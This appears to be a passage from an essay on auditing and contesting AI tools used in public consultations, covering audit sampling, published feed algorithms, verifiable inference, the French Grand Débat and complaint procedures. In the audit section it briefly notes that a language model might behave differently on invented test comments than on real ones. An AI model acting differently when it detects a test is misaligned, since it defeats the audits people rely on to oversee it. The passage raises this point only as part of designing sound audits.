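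With a language model, the operator also has to allow for random variation. Suppose a council reruns 1,000 old comments through a new version of its summariser, and 120 end up under a different heading. If two runs of the old version already differ on 80 comments, the update accounts for only about 40 of the changes. The council should then read the comments that moved. Forty scattered changes are probably harmless, but if 40 objections to the bypass have all moved from "safety" to "other", the council has a reason to keep the old version.

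None of this can stop an operator who controls the servers from installing something else. Urgent repairs also can't always wait for a rerun, so a workable compromise is to let the operator install an emergency fix at once. The operator would then have to publish the change and the results of a rerun within a week, or the old version would return automatically.

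## What open code, data and audits can and cannot show

An operator may promise to freeze a tool's rules or to test each update on old cases, but participants can rely on the promise only if an outsider can check it. Operators often respond by calling the tool "open". The word covers at least six things, and an operator can publish some and withhold the rest.

| What the operator publishes | Which power it exposes | What stays hidden |
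|---|---|---|
| Code | The aggregation rule, the order of statements and any fixed filters | How a model inside the tool behaves |
| Input data, such as votes and comments | Aggregation and framing, since others can compare the result with what people submitted | Contributions that never reached the published file |
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | Slant in the model, since others can test it as often as they like | Where the slant came from |
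| Instructions to the model | Framing, and agenda power if they tell the model to leave something out | How closely the model follows them |
| Moderation log | Agenda power over which answers got through | What people would have submitted if they had expected approval |
| Proof that the published version is the one running | Update power | Whether that version is fair |

These parts are more useful together. If a council publishes its counting code but not the votes, outsiders know how it should have counted but not whether it did. If it also publishes the votes but not the moderation log, they can reproduce the result but won't know if a moderator rejected a statement such as "We should not build it at all". Outsiders could recalculate Community Notes scores because X publishes the ratings as well as the code.

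People can read all of a program's code and still miss something hidden in it. Technology Liberation Front's *Hiding Bad Code Is Easy, Finding It Is Hard* (2006) describes a computer security course that Avi Rubin taught in 2004. Groups of students spent a third of the term building simple electronic voting machines and the next third adding a back door that let a voter change both the totals and the audit log without leaving a trace. Unintentional errors can also persist in public code. Anyone could read the code of Polis, yet the bug that put its statements in random order lasted about 16 months.

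### Software independence

Elections raised this problem before AI did. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a standard that does not require trust in the code. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault or change in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

Rivest's maxim in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (2008) is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". In his thought experiment, a voting system depends on its software if someone could secretly replace that software and then rig the election without fear of discovery. A touch-screen machine that keeps votes only in its memory fails this test because a recount would use the same records, while a scanner that reads paper ballots passes because officials can count the paper by hand.

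The votes in a Polis conversation can meet this standard. If the sponsor publishes the full table of votes, anyone can calculate each statement's group-aware consensus without using Polis's software. Anyone can do the same with the votes that Anthropic and its partner published from Collective Constitutional AI.

But the table has to be accurate. Some of the cryptographic voting systems that Rivest describes give voters a receipt that lets them check that the system recorded their vote, without showing anyone else how they voted. A consultation could give each participant a random code for finding their own row in the table. Suppose an operator alters 20 people's votes and each of them has a one in ten chance of checking. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, so the check can work even if most participants never use their codes.

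Receipts do not reveal votes that the operator has added. Rivest discusses a similar gap in polling stations that keep the list of voters only in software, where auditors cannot independently check whether the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. A consultation open to anybody with the link has the same weakness. One that invites people chosen by lot can avoid it by having somebody other than the operator keep the list.

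Rivest also distinguishes a strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct an error without holding the election again. A tool that only counts votes or summarises comments can meet this condition if the operator keeps the original votes or comments. The condition would be harder for the Habermas Machine to meet, because if a fault in its simulated election put the wrong statements in front of a group, the members would critique those statements and then have to start again.

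More seriously for steering tools, the standard covers only what happens after people have made their choices. Rivest gives the example of a touch screen that shows one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. This falls outside the definition, because there is no correct outcome to protect until the voter has chosen. Steering tools have much of their influence before people choose, through the order of statements, the wording of drafts and the suggestions of a writing assistant. A consultation could therefore be captured even if anybody could verify its count.

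### Checking a summary by sampling

Suppose 10,000 residents comment on a proposed bypass and a language model summarizes their comments in two pages. Outsiders can't check the summary by recomputing it, as they could a vote count, because there is no single correct text and the wording varies from run to run. If they have the model's weights, the instructions it was given and the comments, they can run it many times and see whether the published summary is typical of the model's output. Without the weights or the instructions, they have to read the comments and compare them with the summary themselves.

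They don't have to read everything. Auditors can draw comments at random and look for the main point of each one in the summary. If the summary leaves out a share d of the comments, the chance that n checks find at least one omission is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If the model dropped 5% of the comments, checking 60 comments at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one that was dropped. The chance would be about the same for a million comments as for 10,000.

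| Share of comments left out | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 14% | About 1,200 |

The last row would be 25 residents out of 10,000, perhaps everyone on the street nearest the new road. A random sample will probably miss them, so auditors should also look separately at groups with an obvious stake in the decision.

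A single omission proves little, because any two-page summary has to leave things out. The more important test is whether it leaves out one side more often. Suppose it omits 5% of the comments for the bypass and 15% of those against. Checking 30 comments on each side would turn up about one or two omissions among the supporters and four or five among the opponents, a gap that could easily be chance. Checking 300 on each side would turn up about 15 and 45, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Detecting a slant of this size therefore takes hundreds of checks, which a small team could do in a few days.

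The auditors should agree beforehand on what counts as covering a comment, and two of them should judge each comment separately. The operator must not choose the sample or learn it before the summary is final, since it could then pass the audit just by making sure those comments appear. Colorado's election officials roll ten-sided dice in public to select the ballots they audit, and a council could select comments the same way. The auditors also have to draw from everything residents sent in, including what the moderators removed.

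Sampling real comments may reveal problems that testing a tool with invented ones could miss. Rivest warns that malicious code in a voting machine might detect a test and work correctly until the election. A language model might also treat a few hundred tidy, invented comments differently from residents' own.

### Team Mirai's blocked terms

Open code is best at exposing explicit choices, such as the list of blocked terms in Team Mirai's published chatbot code. Anyone can read the terms there without special access or statistical analysis. A voter talking to the chatbot might have noticed an evasive answer, but could not have told whether it came from a rule or a misunderstanding.

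Outsiders can't tell from the list how much the restriction mattered without records of how often a blocked term came up and how the chatbot responded. Blocking a term did no harm if nobody mentioned it, but may have mattered a great deal if it came up in hundreds of conversations.

The party's code also cannot show limits inside Claude, the closed model that wrote the answers, such as any tendency to avoid a subject that it acquired in training. Publishing Claude's weights would not provide a second list of blocked terms, because a model stores such tendencies across billions of numbers. Researchers would still have to question the model and study its answers, but with the weights they could do so without Anthropic's permission and on a version that nobody could change.

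### X's feed algorithm

X has published the code of the feed that recommends posts to its users, a prominent example of a company doing this for a system built around a trained model. The feed is not a steering tool, since it does not record a group's decision, but steering tools are increasingly built this way too.

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X recommends. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released the code on 20 January, and that Musk had also promised monthly releases with notes explaining the changes. The European Union had fined X 120 million euros the previous December over a lack of transparency, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

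In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called X's release a "redacted" version of its algorithm. The researchers interviewed for the article said the release lacked the weights that determine how much each kind of reaction counts, the data X used to train the model, and the trained model itself. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, could not reproduce the feed without the model.

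The formula in the code shows why these gaps matter. According to X (2026), a model based on xAI's Grok predicts how likely a user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking a post, replying to it or blocking its author. The system then adds up the predictions:

final score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

In 2023, when the company did publish its weights, a reply was worth 27 reposts. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 2% chance of each. If a repost counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.27, or 0.37, and the second scores 0.02 + 0.54, or 0.56. If a reply counts as only 5, the first scores 0.15 and the second 0.12. The order reverses although the published formula is the same. (These weights are separate from the model's own weights, which produce the predictions.)

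The predictions are also harder to examine than the hand-written rules they replaced. The 2023 system used more of these rules, and X says it has since removed nearly all of them. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) presents the argument that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the algorithm, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. If this is right, someone could read all the code and find nothing political in it.

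X has filled some of the gaps. In May it added a small trained model, so that outsiders could run the whole process, though not with the model that ranks real feeds. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the August release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights for the different signals and the filters that hide posts. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said that people could run the ranker themselves. The report did not list training data among the additions.

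The August release also included a tool that may help ordinary users more than the code does. It shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit how many others see them (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Polis could similarly start showing participants whether a moderator has approved their statements.

A published weight is also useful only while the platform still uses it. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* pointed out about the 2023 release. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk promised regular updates to that release but did not deliver them. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and then invite outside reviewers to confirm that the company runs the published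 code. X does not seem to have announced any such review since.

### Proving which version ran

Outside reviewers can inspect a server on the day they visit. Cryptographers and chip makers are working on methods that could provide evidence for every run.

To provide a cryptographic proof of correct execution, the operator first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that fixes its weights without revealing them. For each output, the operator then produces a proof that this model generated the text from the given input. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but generating it takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could do this for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Without a proof, the same calculation takes a modern chip about a second. Methods have been improving,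 but the largest models are many times bigger, so the technique is currently better suited to one important summary from a modest model than to thousands of conversations with a leading one.

Secure hardware requires much less computation. A special chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Outsiders compare the signed fingerprint with that of the published version. Some of Nvidia's data centre chips can do this for large models and usually run only slightly slower. However, people then have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. The TEE.fail attack showed in October 2025 that somebody with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract such keys from Intel and AMD systems. This weakness matters here because the operator, whom outsiders want to check,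 often has access to the server. Running the tool in a data centre that the operator doesn't control would help.

Both methods could limit update power, since an operator could not secretly swap the model halfway through a consultation, but neither can show that the model is fair. Rivest similarly pointed out that confirming a voting machine runs the certified software does not establish that the software is free of errors. Software tools have since made it easier to prove that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to write the specification, and "summarise these comments fairly" is hard to state precisely enough to prove.

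An operator could also run the genuine model 100 times and publish the summary they liked best, with a valid proof. To prevent this, the operator would have to commit beforehand to the instructions, the list of comments and the random number that starts the run, so that only one output is possible.

### Does inspection give anybody power?

Wichers makes the main objection to relying on openness, arguing that people may be able to read an algorithm's code, and even modify a copy, without being able to contest the value choices in it. By the time they read the code, it has already determined which views entered the political process. On the tests for capture, openness helps people notice an influence but does not directly help them undo it.

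Twitter's 2023 code release illustrates this. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, collected early reactions to the code. Readers learned that a paid subscription could double a post's score among people who did not follow its author and quadruple it among those who did. Someone promptly submitted a change to reduce this advantage, but only the company could decide whether to adopt it. X says its engineers will also consider outsiders' changes to the 2026 code, but the company still decides which to adopt.

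Exposure can make abuse harder even if readers cannot change anything themselves, because an operator who knows that others will look has to give up the abuse, hide it better or defend it in public. In 2023 readers found code that measured how often Twitter displayed posts from specific groups of users, and the company deleted that code after they publicised it. xAI withdrew its instruction to Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk after users saw it.

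Deleting the measurement code from the public copy did not prove that Twitter had stopped measuring. How much the risk of exposure deters an operator depends on who is watching and what they can do. Team Mirai has to win votes, so an embarrassing list of blocked terms could hurt it. A consultancy with a long contract and no competitors may face only a week of bad press. Exposure also requires readers with time and skill. X's feed attracts many of them, but a parish council's summariser may have none unless the council pays for an audit.

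Partial openness can make abuse easier. Thickstun complained that the January release gave a pretence of transparency by suggesting that people could use it for oversight when they could not. Hutchinson notes that Musk kept citing the incomplete 2023 code as evidence of X's openness. An operator who publishes only the harmless parts may gain trust without giving up any power, so a sponsor should list what it has withheld and give a reason for each item.

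### What openness costs

Publishing what people submitted can expose them. Even with names removed from a table of votes, a pattern of votes can identify somebody. Suppose a manager knows how an employee voted on 12 statements. If each statement split participants evenly and the votes were unrelated, only about one other participant in 4,096 would match by chance. In a consultation with 1,000 people, the matching row would probably be the employee's, and the manager could read the rest of their votes. Real votes are more lopsided and tend to be correlated, so the manager would need to know more than 12, but the median Polis conversation has about 32 votes per participant. Written comments are riskier still, since they often mention a street, a job or an illness.

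An employer or a relative could also demand to see the random code that lets a participant find their own row. Rivest's cryptographic receipts avoid this problem because they don't reveal the vote, but they are harder to explain to participants. A simpler option is to publish only totals and let a few auditors see everything in confidence. But if the operator picks the auditors, the public would again have to trust the operator. In a consultation on a bypass, supporters and opponents could each name an auditor.

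Openness also helps people who want to game a tool, as the simulated attacks on Community Notes showed. In January, X withheld the feed's weights, citing security. It published them seven months later, so it had either overstated the danger or decided to accept it.

Unlike a platform that runs continuously, a month-long consultation can avoid the trade-off between openness and preventing cheating. The operator can publish the aggregation rule at the start, because participants need to know how their votes will count, and wait until voting closes to publish details that would mostly help cheats, such as the exact settings for detecting duplicate accounts. The operator should publish a cryptographic hash of those details on the first day so that anyone can later confirm they did not change.

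## Whether rival systems keep designers in check

People who notice that a designer has influenced a result still need a way to do something about it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice.

The argument for rival systems is that designers won't tilt the results if they expect participants to leave for another tool. This only works if participants notice the tilt and have a better tool to move to, and if the designer needs them to stay. Hirschman also pointed out that exit can weaken voice, meaning complaints and other pressure for change from within, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. One of his examples was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries,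 partly because the customers most likely to complain had already switched.

People who distrust a steering tool can switch providers or fork the tool, which means making an independent copy and running it under different control. They can also leave the tool in place and have somebody else analyse the same input.

### The Spanish Wikipedia fork

In early 2002 Wikipedia was about a year old and ran on servers belonging to Bomis, a company owned by Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. That February Larry Sanger, whom Bomis had hired to organise the project, mentioned that the company might soon sell advertisements on the site. The volunteers who wrote the Spanish edition left and set up their own encyclopaedia, the Enciclopedia Libre.

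*‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011) is an interview about the split with Edgar Enyedy, one of the volunteers' leaders. Their other complaints included outdated software and pressure to translate English articles instead of writing their own. Wikipedia's licence allowed anyone to copy the content, but Bomis had not kept the downloadable database up to date, so the volunteers moved their articles one by one to a server at the University of Seville. This was possible only because the project was small. All the Wikipedias together had little more than 20,000 articles, and 20 to 25 people worked on the Spanish one every day.

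The Spanish Wikipedia stalled for at least a year, but within two years it was larger than the fork. By 2011 it had almost 700,000 articles, compared with about 45,000 in the fork. The Wikipedia article *Enciclopedia Libre Universal en Español* lists the fork as inactive, with one active user in September 2023.

Enyedy says the fork was never supposed to last and was "merely a form of pressure". After the split, Wikipedia promised not to carry advertising, moved to a .org address and came under a non-profit foundation, all of which Enyedy had asked for. Accounts differ on whether the fork caused these changes. According to *In the news* (2011) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, Wales said the fork provoked no changes and that he had never wanted advertising. Sanger replied that Wales had long favoured advertising, and that the fork might have tipped the decision against it.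 All three men had reputations to defend. The order of events fits Enyedy's account, but a volunteer project might have made the same choices without the fork.

If the fork did have an effect, it was probably because the people who left had been writing the articles, and other language editions could have followed them. Participants in a consultation have less leverage. Residents who distrust a council's moderator could copy Polis's code and rerun the conversation about the bypass on their own server, but the council would still decide whether to build the road. Similarly, anyone can rescore X's Community Notes under a different rule, but only X can display the results under posts on X.

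### France's official debate and its rival

In January 2019 the French government opened the Grand Débat National, a public consultation meant to answer the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. The minister Sébastien Lecornu told the lower house of parliament that 475,439 people had made 1,932,881 contributions online.

The government chose four themes: the environment, taxes and spending, the organisation of the state, and democracy. It first took advice from the National Commission for Public Debate, an independent authority. *Mission d'accompagnement et de conseil pour le Grand Débat National*, the report by the commission's president (Jouanno, 2019), records several disagreements between the commission and the government. The commission had proposed a website where people could make proposals on any subject and support or comment on each other's. It objected when the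 government decided to use questionnaires on its four themes. It also advised against announcing "red lines", meaning decisions the government would not reconsider. The government insisted on editing and approving the commission's guide for local meetings, so the guide could no longer carry the commission's logo.

A group of Yellow Vests responded with a rival site, the Vrai Débat ("real debate"), where people could vote on each other's proposals. It drew 25,000 proposals and a million votes, according to The Connexion's *French Grand Debat gathers 2 million ideas*. The same company, Cap Collectif, supplied the software for both sites, so the difference between them came from what each sponsor asked for. In *Petit bilan du Grand Débat National* (2019), the political scientist Dimitri Courant argues that without any ranking, the most popular proposals on the official site disappeared among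 the rest, and the government kept control of what emerged.

People did raise different subjects on the two sites. Suignard, Escoffier and colleagues (2021), in *Que peuvent les algorithmes de plongement de mots pour l’analyse sociologique*, compared what people wrote about the environment. People on the official site wrote more about climate change and the need for citizens to change their habits, while those on the Vrai Débat wrote more about speed limits, food, the treatment of animals and the cost of living. The researchers, who work for the electricity company EDF, concluded that the official framing had strongly shaped the answers. But the two sites also attracted different people, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the questions.

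Open-ended questions let participants raise some subjects outside the four official themes. Health was not one of those themes, but Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the prime minister admitted it had "invited itself" into the debate.

The Vrai Débat gave its participants a better way to show which proposals were popular, but it could not make the government respond to those proposals. If the angriest people used it instead of the official debate, it may even have made the official results more comfortable for the government, in the way Hirschman described. Nobody collected data on how many did.

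### Rereading the official answers

The government published the answers from the official site, so others could analyse them without persuading anyone to leave the site. The polling firm OpinionWay did the official analysis and passed the open-ended questions to a text analysis company, QWAM. According to OpinionWay's account for the ESOMAR Foundation, it had two and a half weeks to deal with more than five million written answers.

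Myriam Bégel and Guillaume Vizier finished their own analysis of the main questionnaires the day before the official results came out. In *Méthodologie d’une analyse du Grand Débat National* (2021), they explain that they counted the most frequent words and phrases, and that the official results confirmed the majority opinions they had found. Their method was good enough to check the headline results but too rough to check the percentages. For example, it counted many uses of "plus confiance", which can mean either "more trust" or "no longer any trust".

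In *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations*, Bellet, Denis and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the percentages but could not. The companies had not published their code or the category they had assigned to each answer. Descriptions of the method also conflicted. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the work relied on human intelligence assisted by software, not on artificial intelligence, while the official report on the study mentioned deep learning.

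The researchers sorted the answers into the official categories again, using four standard methods. One question asked whom people trusted most to represent them. The table shows the share of answers in the two largest official categories.

| Analysis | Local elected officials | Lack of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 27.4% | 23.2% |
| TF-IDF | 31.1% | 34.4% |
| Mangoes | 38.7% | 37.4% |
| fastText | 30.8% | 48.1% |
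| BERT | 32.4% | 49.8% |

The researchers' results aren't good evidence that the official analysis played down distrust. Three of their four methods ranked lack of trust first, which would have been awkward for the government, but their software tended to put each answer in several categories, and this inflated most of the figures. As a share of all labels assigned, "lack of trust" made up between 17% and 20% under the four methods and 23% in the official analysis.

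Bellet and colleagues found stronger evidence of error when they read answers by hand. On the question of who should provide alternatives to the car, the official analysis put 43.4% of answers under public bodies, while the researchers' reading gave 54.5%. They also found that about 7,000 people had said individuals should find their own solutions, in answers such as "it's my problem". The official analysis had no category for this view, although it had categories for less common ones. Across the open-ended questions, it left 15% to 30% of answers unclassified. The researchers do not question the companies' seriousness or impartiality, and nothing in their findings suggests a consistent bias towards the government.

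Asseh, Dreuil and colleagues (2025) later reanalyzed the same data in *Et si l’IA était au service de la démocratie*, linking each person's answers across the questions instead of treating each question separately. They found that nearly three quarters of respondents expressed distrust or discontent on at least one theme. This doesn't contradict the official 23%, which came from a single question. They describe their software, Arlequin AI, as free of bias, but two of them founded the company that makes it, so their report also advertises a product. They do accept that no reanalysis can correct the government's choice of questions.

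The rereadings therefore supported the official headlines but also revealed errors in the details and a pattern that the official format had hidden. Most of this came too late to matter, after President Macron had announced his response in April 2019. The government told the Assemblée nationale that a full analysis had confirmed the results it presented that month, but the same contractors had produced both the results and the full analysis. AI can now read millions of answers much faster, so a sponsor could publish the contributions and wait a few weeks before deciding.

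Rivals are also limited to analysing what the sponsor releases. Officials digitised complaint notebooks from more than 16,000 town halls, along with some 27,000 letters and emails, for the contractors to use. Bégel and Vizier noted that a year later the government had not published this material and had no plans to.

### Competitors that copy the method without the data

Competition can spread a good design without the data outsiders need to check it. Meta and TikTok introduced crowd-rated notes after X did, and Meta said it would start from X's published algorithm. But Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, point out that the two companies copied X's Community Notes "without the data transparency". Silverman and Mantzarlis track the share of AI-written notes on X, which they can do only because X releases the data. X sometimes pauses these releases without explanation.

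Outsiders could not run the same check to find out whether AI accounts had come to dominate Meta's notes. Someone who left X for Facebook because they distrusted Musk's control of the rules would get an owner who had made no similar promise, but they would be less likely to notice if the notes became biased. Companies compete on features that users see every day, such as how quickly notes appear. Few people choose a social network because its ratings can be downloaded, so competition puts little pressure on companies to publish them.

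### What makes it hard to leave

Crowd-rated notes also have strong network effects, meaning the tool becomes more useful as more people use it. Under X's main scoring formula, a note with an average unexplained approval of 0.5 and 60 ratings scores about 0.43, above the 0.40 needed for display. On a rival site with a tenth of the raters, the same note might get six ratings and score 0.20. The rival would display fewer notes even if its rules were fairer, giving people less reason to join.

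A consultation tool with a few hundred participants depends less on network effects, but its sponsor may still face switching costs. If retraining staff and moving old records would cost a council £30,000, the council will switch only if a rival is worth at least that much more. The current supplier can let its service get worse by almost that amount without losing the contract. The council may also want to compare this year's results with last year's, which is hard to do after changing tools.

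The participants in a consultation usually can't choose the provider. OpinionWay got the Grand Débat work through a contract that the government's information service had put out to tender in 2015. The commission had recommended university research laboratories for the analysis, but the government made the decision. Residents can refuse to take part, but then the consultation leaves out their views.

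Competition between providers therefore makes them responsive to sponsors. That helps participants if the sponsor wants an accurate result. If the sponsor wants a convenient one, a provider that embarrasses its clients with its summaries may lose business to one that flatters them. Credit-rating agencies face a similar temptation, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings.

### Five mediators built on one model

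Several providers may also make the same mistakes. Suppose five AI mediators each have to judge whether a proposal has a group's support, and each gets it wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

A majority of the five is therefore wrong about 6% of the time. If all five use the same model and always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single mediator.

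Real systems probably fall between these extremes. The table includes a case in which all five give the same answer half the time and judge independently the other half. It also shows what happens if people review every three-to-two split, assuming the reviewers are always right.

| How the errors are related | Wrong majority | Three-to-two splits | Still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.8% | 25.6% | 0.7% |
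| Shared half the time | 12.9% | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Always shared | 20% | None | 20% |

As the errors become more alike, the mediators disagree less often and are wrong more often. Unanimity is very reassuring if the five mediators are independent, because they would all make the same mistake only about once in 3,000 cases, but it is no evidence that they are right if they share a model.

Tools from different companies aren't necessarily independent, since they may be built on the same model. Even separately trained models can share a slant, as when chatbots from three companies favoured Japan's Communist Party. A sponsor could measure the overlap by giving all the candidate systems the same few hundred test cases and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

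### Who chooses among the rivals?

In an ordinary market, people who disagree about which phone is best can buy different phones, but a town's decision to build a bypass across fields applies to all its residents. If rival systems produce different results, somebody has to decide which one counts, and that person gains agenda power.

More rivals can make this worse. Imagine that 52% of residents' comments oppose a bypass, and that honest analyses of those comments miss the true figure by random amounts with a standard deviation of four points. A single analysis will report 52% on average. A council that wants the bypass could commission three analyses and use the lowest figure, which would average about 48.6%. With five analyses, the lowest would average about 47.3%. The council could then report that only a minority of comments oppose the bypass, even though every analysis was honest.

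One reply is to name the analysis that will count before the first comment arrives, just as a voting rule is set before a vote. The council could still pick a provider it expects to be friendly. To prevent that, it could agree on a shortlist with the bypass's supporters and opponents, then draw the provider by lot after the consultation closes. If the result is a single percentage, the council could also commit to using the median of three analyses, but this wouldn't work for written summaries, which have no median.

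Another reply is to use the rivals mainly to find mistakes. The council could promise to have people read the comments whenever two analyses differ by more than five percentage points. In the Grand Débat, this rule would have triggered a review of the question about who should provide alternatives to the car, where two analyses gave 43.4% and 54.5%, if the second had been done in time. The reviewers gain some power, but only over the disputed results, and everyone can see why they became involved. Bellet and colleagues similarly recommend comparing several methods openly and publishing the category of every answer, so that participants can report errors.

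A review that depends on disagreement will miss any mistake that all the systems share. The council should therefore have at least one analysis done without a language model. Two people could each read 300 comments drawn at random and record whether the writer opposes the road. That would estimate the level of opposition to within about six percentage points. Human readers also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the software.

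## Who can challenge the rules, and who should write them

If two analyses of the bypass consultation disagree, residents learn that at least one is wrong, but the council can still use the one it prefers. Residents lack contestability, the ability of people affected by a rule or result to take a challenge to someone who can change it.

Philip Pettit, whose account of domination came up earlier, considers people's ability to contest public decisions one of the two dimensions of democracy. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that public power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest it, and that past consent is not enough. Elections give citizens a role something like a law's author, while contestation lets them act as editors who can send a text back for changes. Pettit thought contestation required reasons from decision-makers that people can dispute, a channel for disputing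 them, and an impartial forum to hear the dispute. He did not want every dispute to go to public debate, because an angry public may be a poor judge of, say, a criminal sentence.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how to apply this idea to AI. It calls a system contestable if the system is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during design. Sarra, one of the scholars it reviews, argues that people need arguments, not just opinions, to contest a decision, so they need to know how the system reached it and why it was justified in their case. Putting a human in charge of a system doesn't make it contestable if nobody can argue with that human.

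For a steering tool, contestability has five parts:

1. Notice: participants learn what the tool did with their input while there is still time to object.
2. Standing: the rules allow them to complain, for themselves or for a group.
3. Reasons: the operator explains how the result came about and defends the choices behind it.
4. An independent judge: somebody other than the operator or sponsor decides.
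5. A remedy: the judge can suspend or reverse the result.

### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose the council receives 10,000 comments on the proposed bypass. Among them, 25 people from Mill Lane, the closest street, write that the bypass would cut off their quickest route to the hospital. The AI summary never mentions the hospital. One of the 25, Priya, thinks the summary left out her group's view.

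Priya can object to the summary leaving out her comment only if she finds out before the council votes. A good system would send every participant the draft summary and point out the sentence, if any, that covers their comment. Priya's message would show that no sentence covers her comment.

The rules should let Priya complain on behalf of her neighbours, because a two-page summary can't include every comment but might include a concern they share. A poster version of *Contestable AI by Design* also allows third parties to contest decisions on behalf of individuals and groups, so a residents' association could file the complaint. In practice, fees would limit who can complain. Forethought's AI arbitrator would charge for each further level of appeal, which suits a dispute between two companies better than a complaint from a resident like Priya.

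The operator explains that the omission happened because it told the model to include any concern raised in at least 1% of comments, and Mill Lane's 25 comments are only 0.25%. When asked why it chose 1%, the operator says that a lower cut-off would have made the summary too long for councillors to read. Now that Priya knows the reason, she can argue against it on the grounds that the cut-off is based on how many people have a concern and ignores how badly the road would affect them.

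The judge might be an ombudsman. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a digital ombudsperson's office, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A judge with access to the comments and the model can rerun the summary several times. If no run mentions the hospital, the operator probably applied its rule correctly. Priya then loses on that point, but she may still win her argument that the rule is bad.

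In that case the judge could order the operator to add a section on streets next to the route, and could postpone the vote until councillors have read it. If they have already voted, the judge could require a new vote. The council may still approve the bypass, because contestability doesn't give Priya a veto. Opponents of the road could file complaints just to delay it, so the judge should suspend a vote only if the complaint has some merit, and should rule within a couple of weeks.

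Existing tools usually lack at least one of the five parts. Polis doesn't notify participants of moderators' decisions, and X alone judges proposals to change its feed code. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, but *Democratic AI is Possible* points out that the Board's policy opinions are only advisory. Someone could therefore win a case without changing the rule behind it. Frazier (2026) adds in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that the Board cannot handle all the appeals it gets and often seems to choose cases that are in the headlines.

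There is also little evidence about how well these designs work. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues noted in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024) that practitioners had evaluated little of the research on contestable AI.

### Correcting the AI on the spot

Some tools let participants correct the AI before anybody needs to complain. At meetings that use software from the Dutch company Dembrane, people talk in small groups and record the conversation on their phones, according to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026). The software transcribes the recordings and can identify themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can check, challenge and refine its interpretation. Habermolt's users can also correct their agents at any time, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Supercooperation*.

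Making corrections during the meeting is faster and cheaper than filing a formal complaint, and people still remember what they meant. If Mill Lane's residents had been at such a meeting, somebody could have mentioned the hospital and had it added within a minute.

But correcting the AI's reading of a comment does not challenge the 1% cut-off or the sponsor's choice of question. The operator may also summarise the corrected notes again after everyone has gone home. And someone who is alone in their opinion may not want to object in front of the room, but might write to an ombudsman. Consultation Guru itself cautions that better analysis does not make an unrepresentative group representative. On-the-spot correction would prevent many complaints about misreadings, but someone still has to judge complaints about the rules.

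### The lawgiver who holds no office

Priya might not have needed to complain if someone with no stake in the result had written the cut-off. Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a similar argument about states in *The Social Contract* (1762). His lawgiver drafts the laws but holds no office and has no right to enact them, which only the people can do, by a free vote. Rousseau's examples include Lycurgus, who in legend gave up the throne before he gave Sparta its laws, and the Greek cities that asked foreigners to write theirs. As a warning, he cites the decemvirs, ten men who wrote Rome's laws while governing it and became tyrants.

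For a steering tool, this would mean that the people who write the rules for moderating and combining views don't run the tool, and that participants approve the rules first. This would prevent an operator from choosing a rule because it expects to like the results. Collective Constitutional AI partly did this. Anthropic left the moderating to its partner, but the organisers set the criteria themselves.

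A lawgiver still has opinions and may write them into the rules without realising it. Somebody also has to interpret the rules after the lawgiver leaves. If the operator does this, it regains some of the power it gave up.

### What rule-writers want for themselves

The political scientist Jon Elster found that the interests of the people who write a constitution often influence the text. Small parties tend to want proportional representation, and a legislature that writes a constitution tends to give legislatures more power. At Poland's Round Table talks in 1989, the ruling communists wanted a strong presidency because they expected their leader, General Jaruzelski, to hold it. Jaruzelski became president, but Lech Wałęsa of the opposition replaced him within two years.

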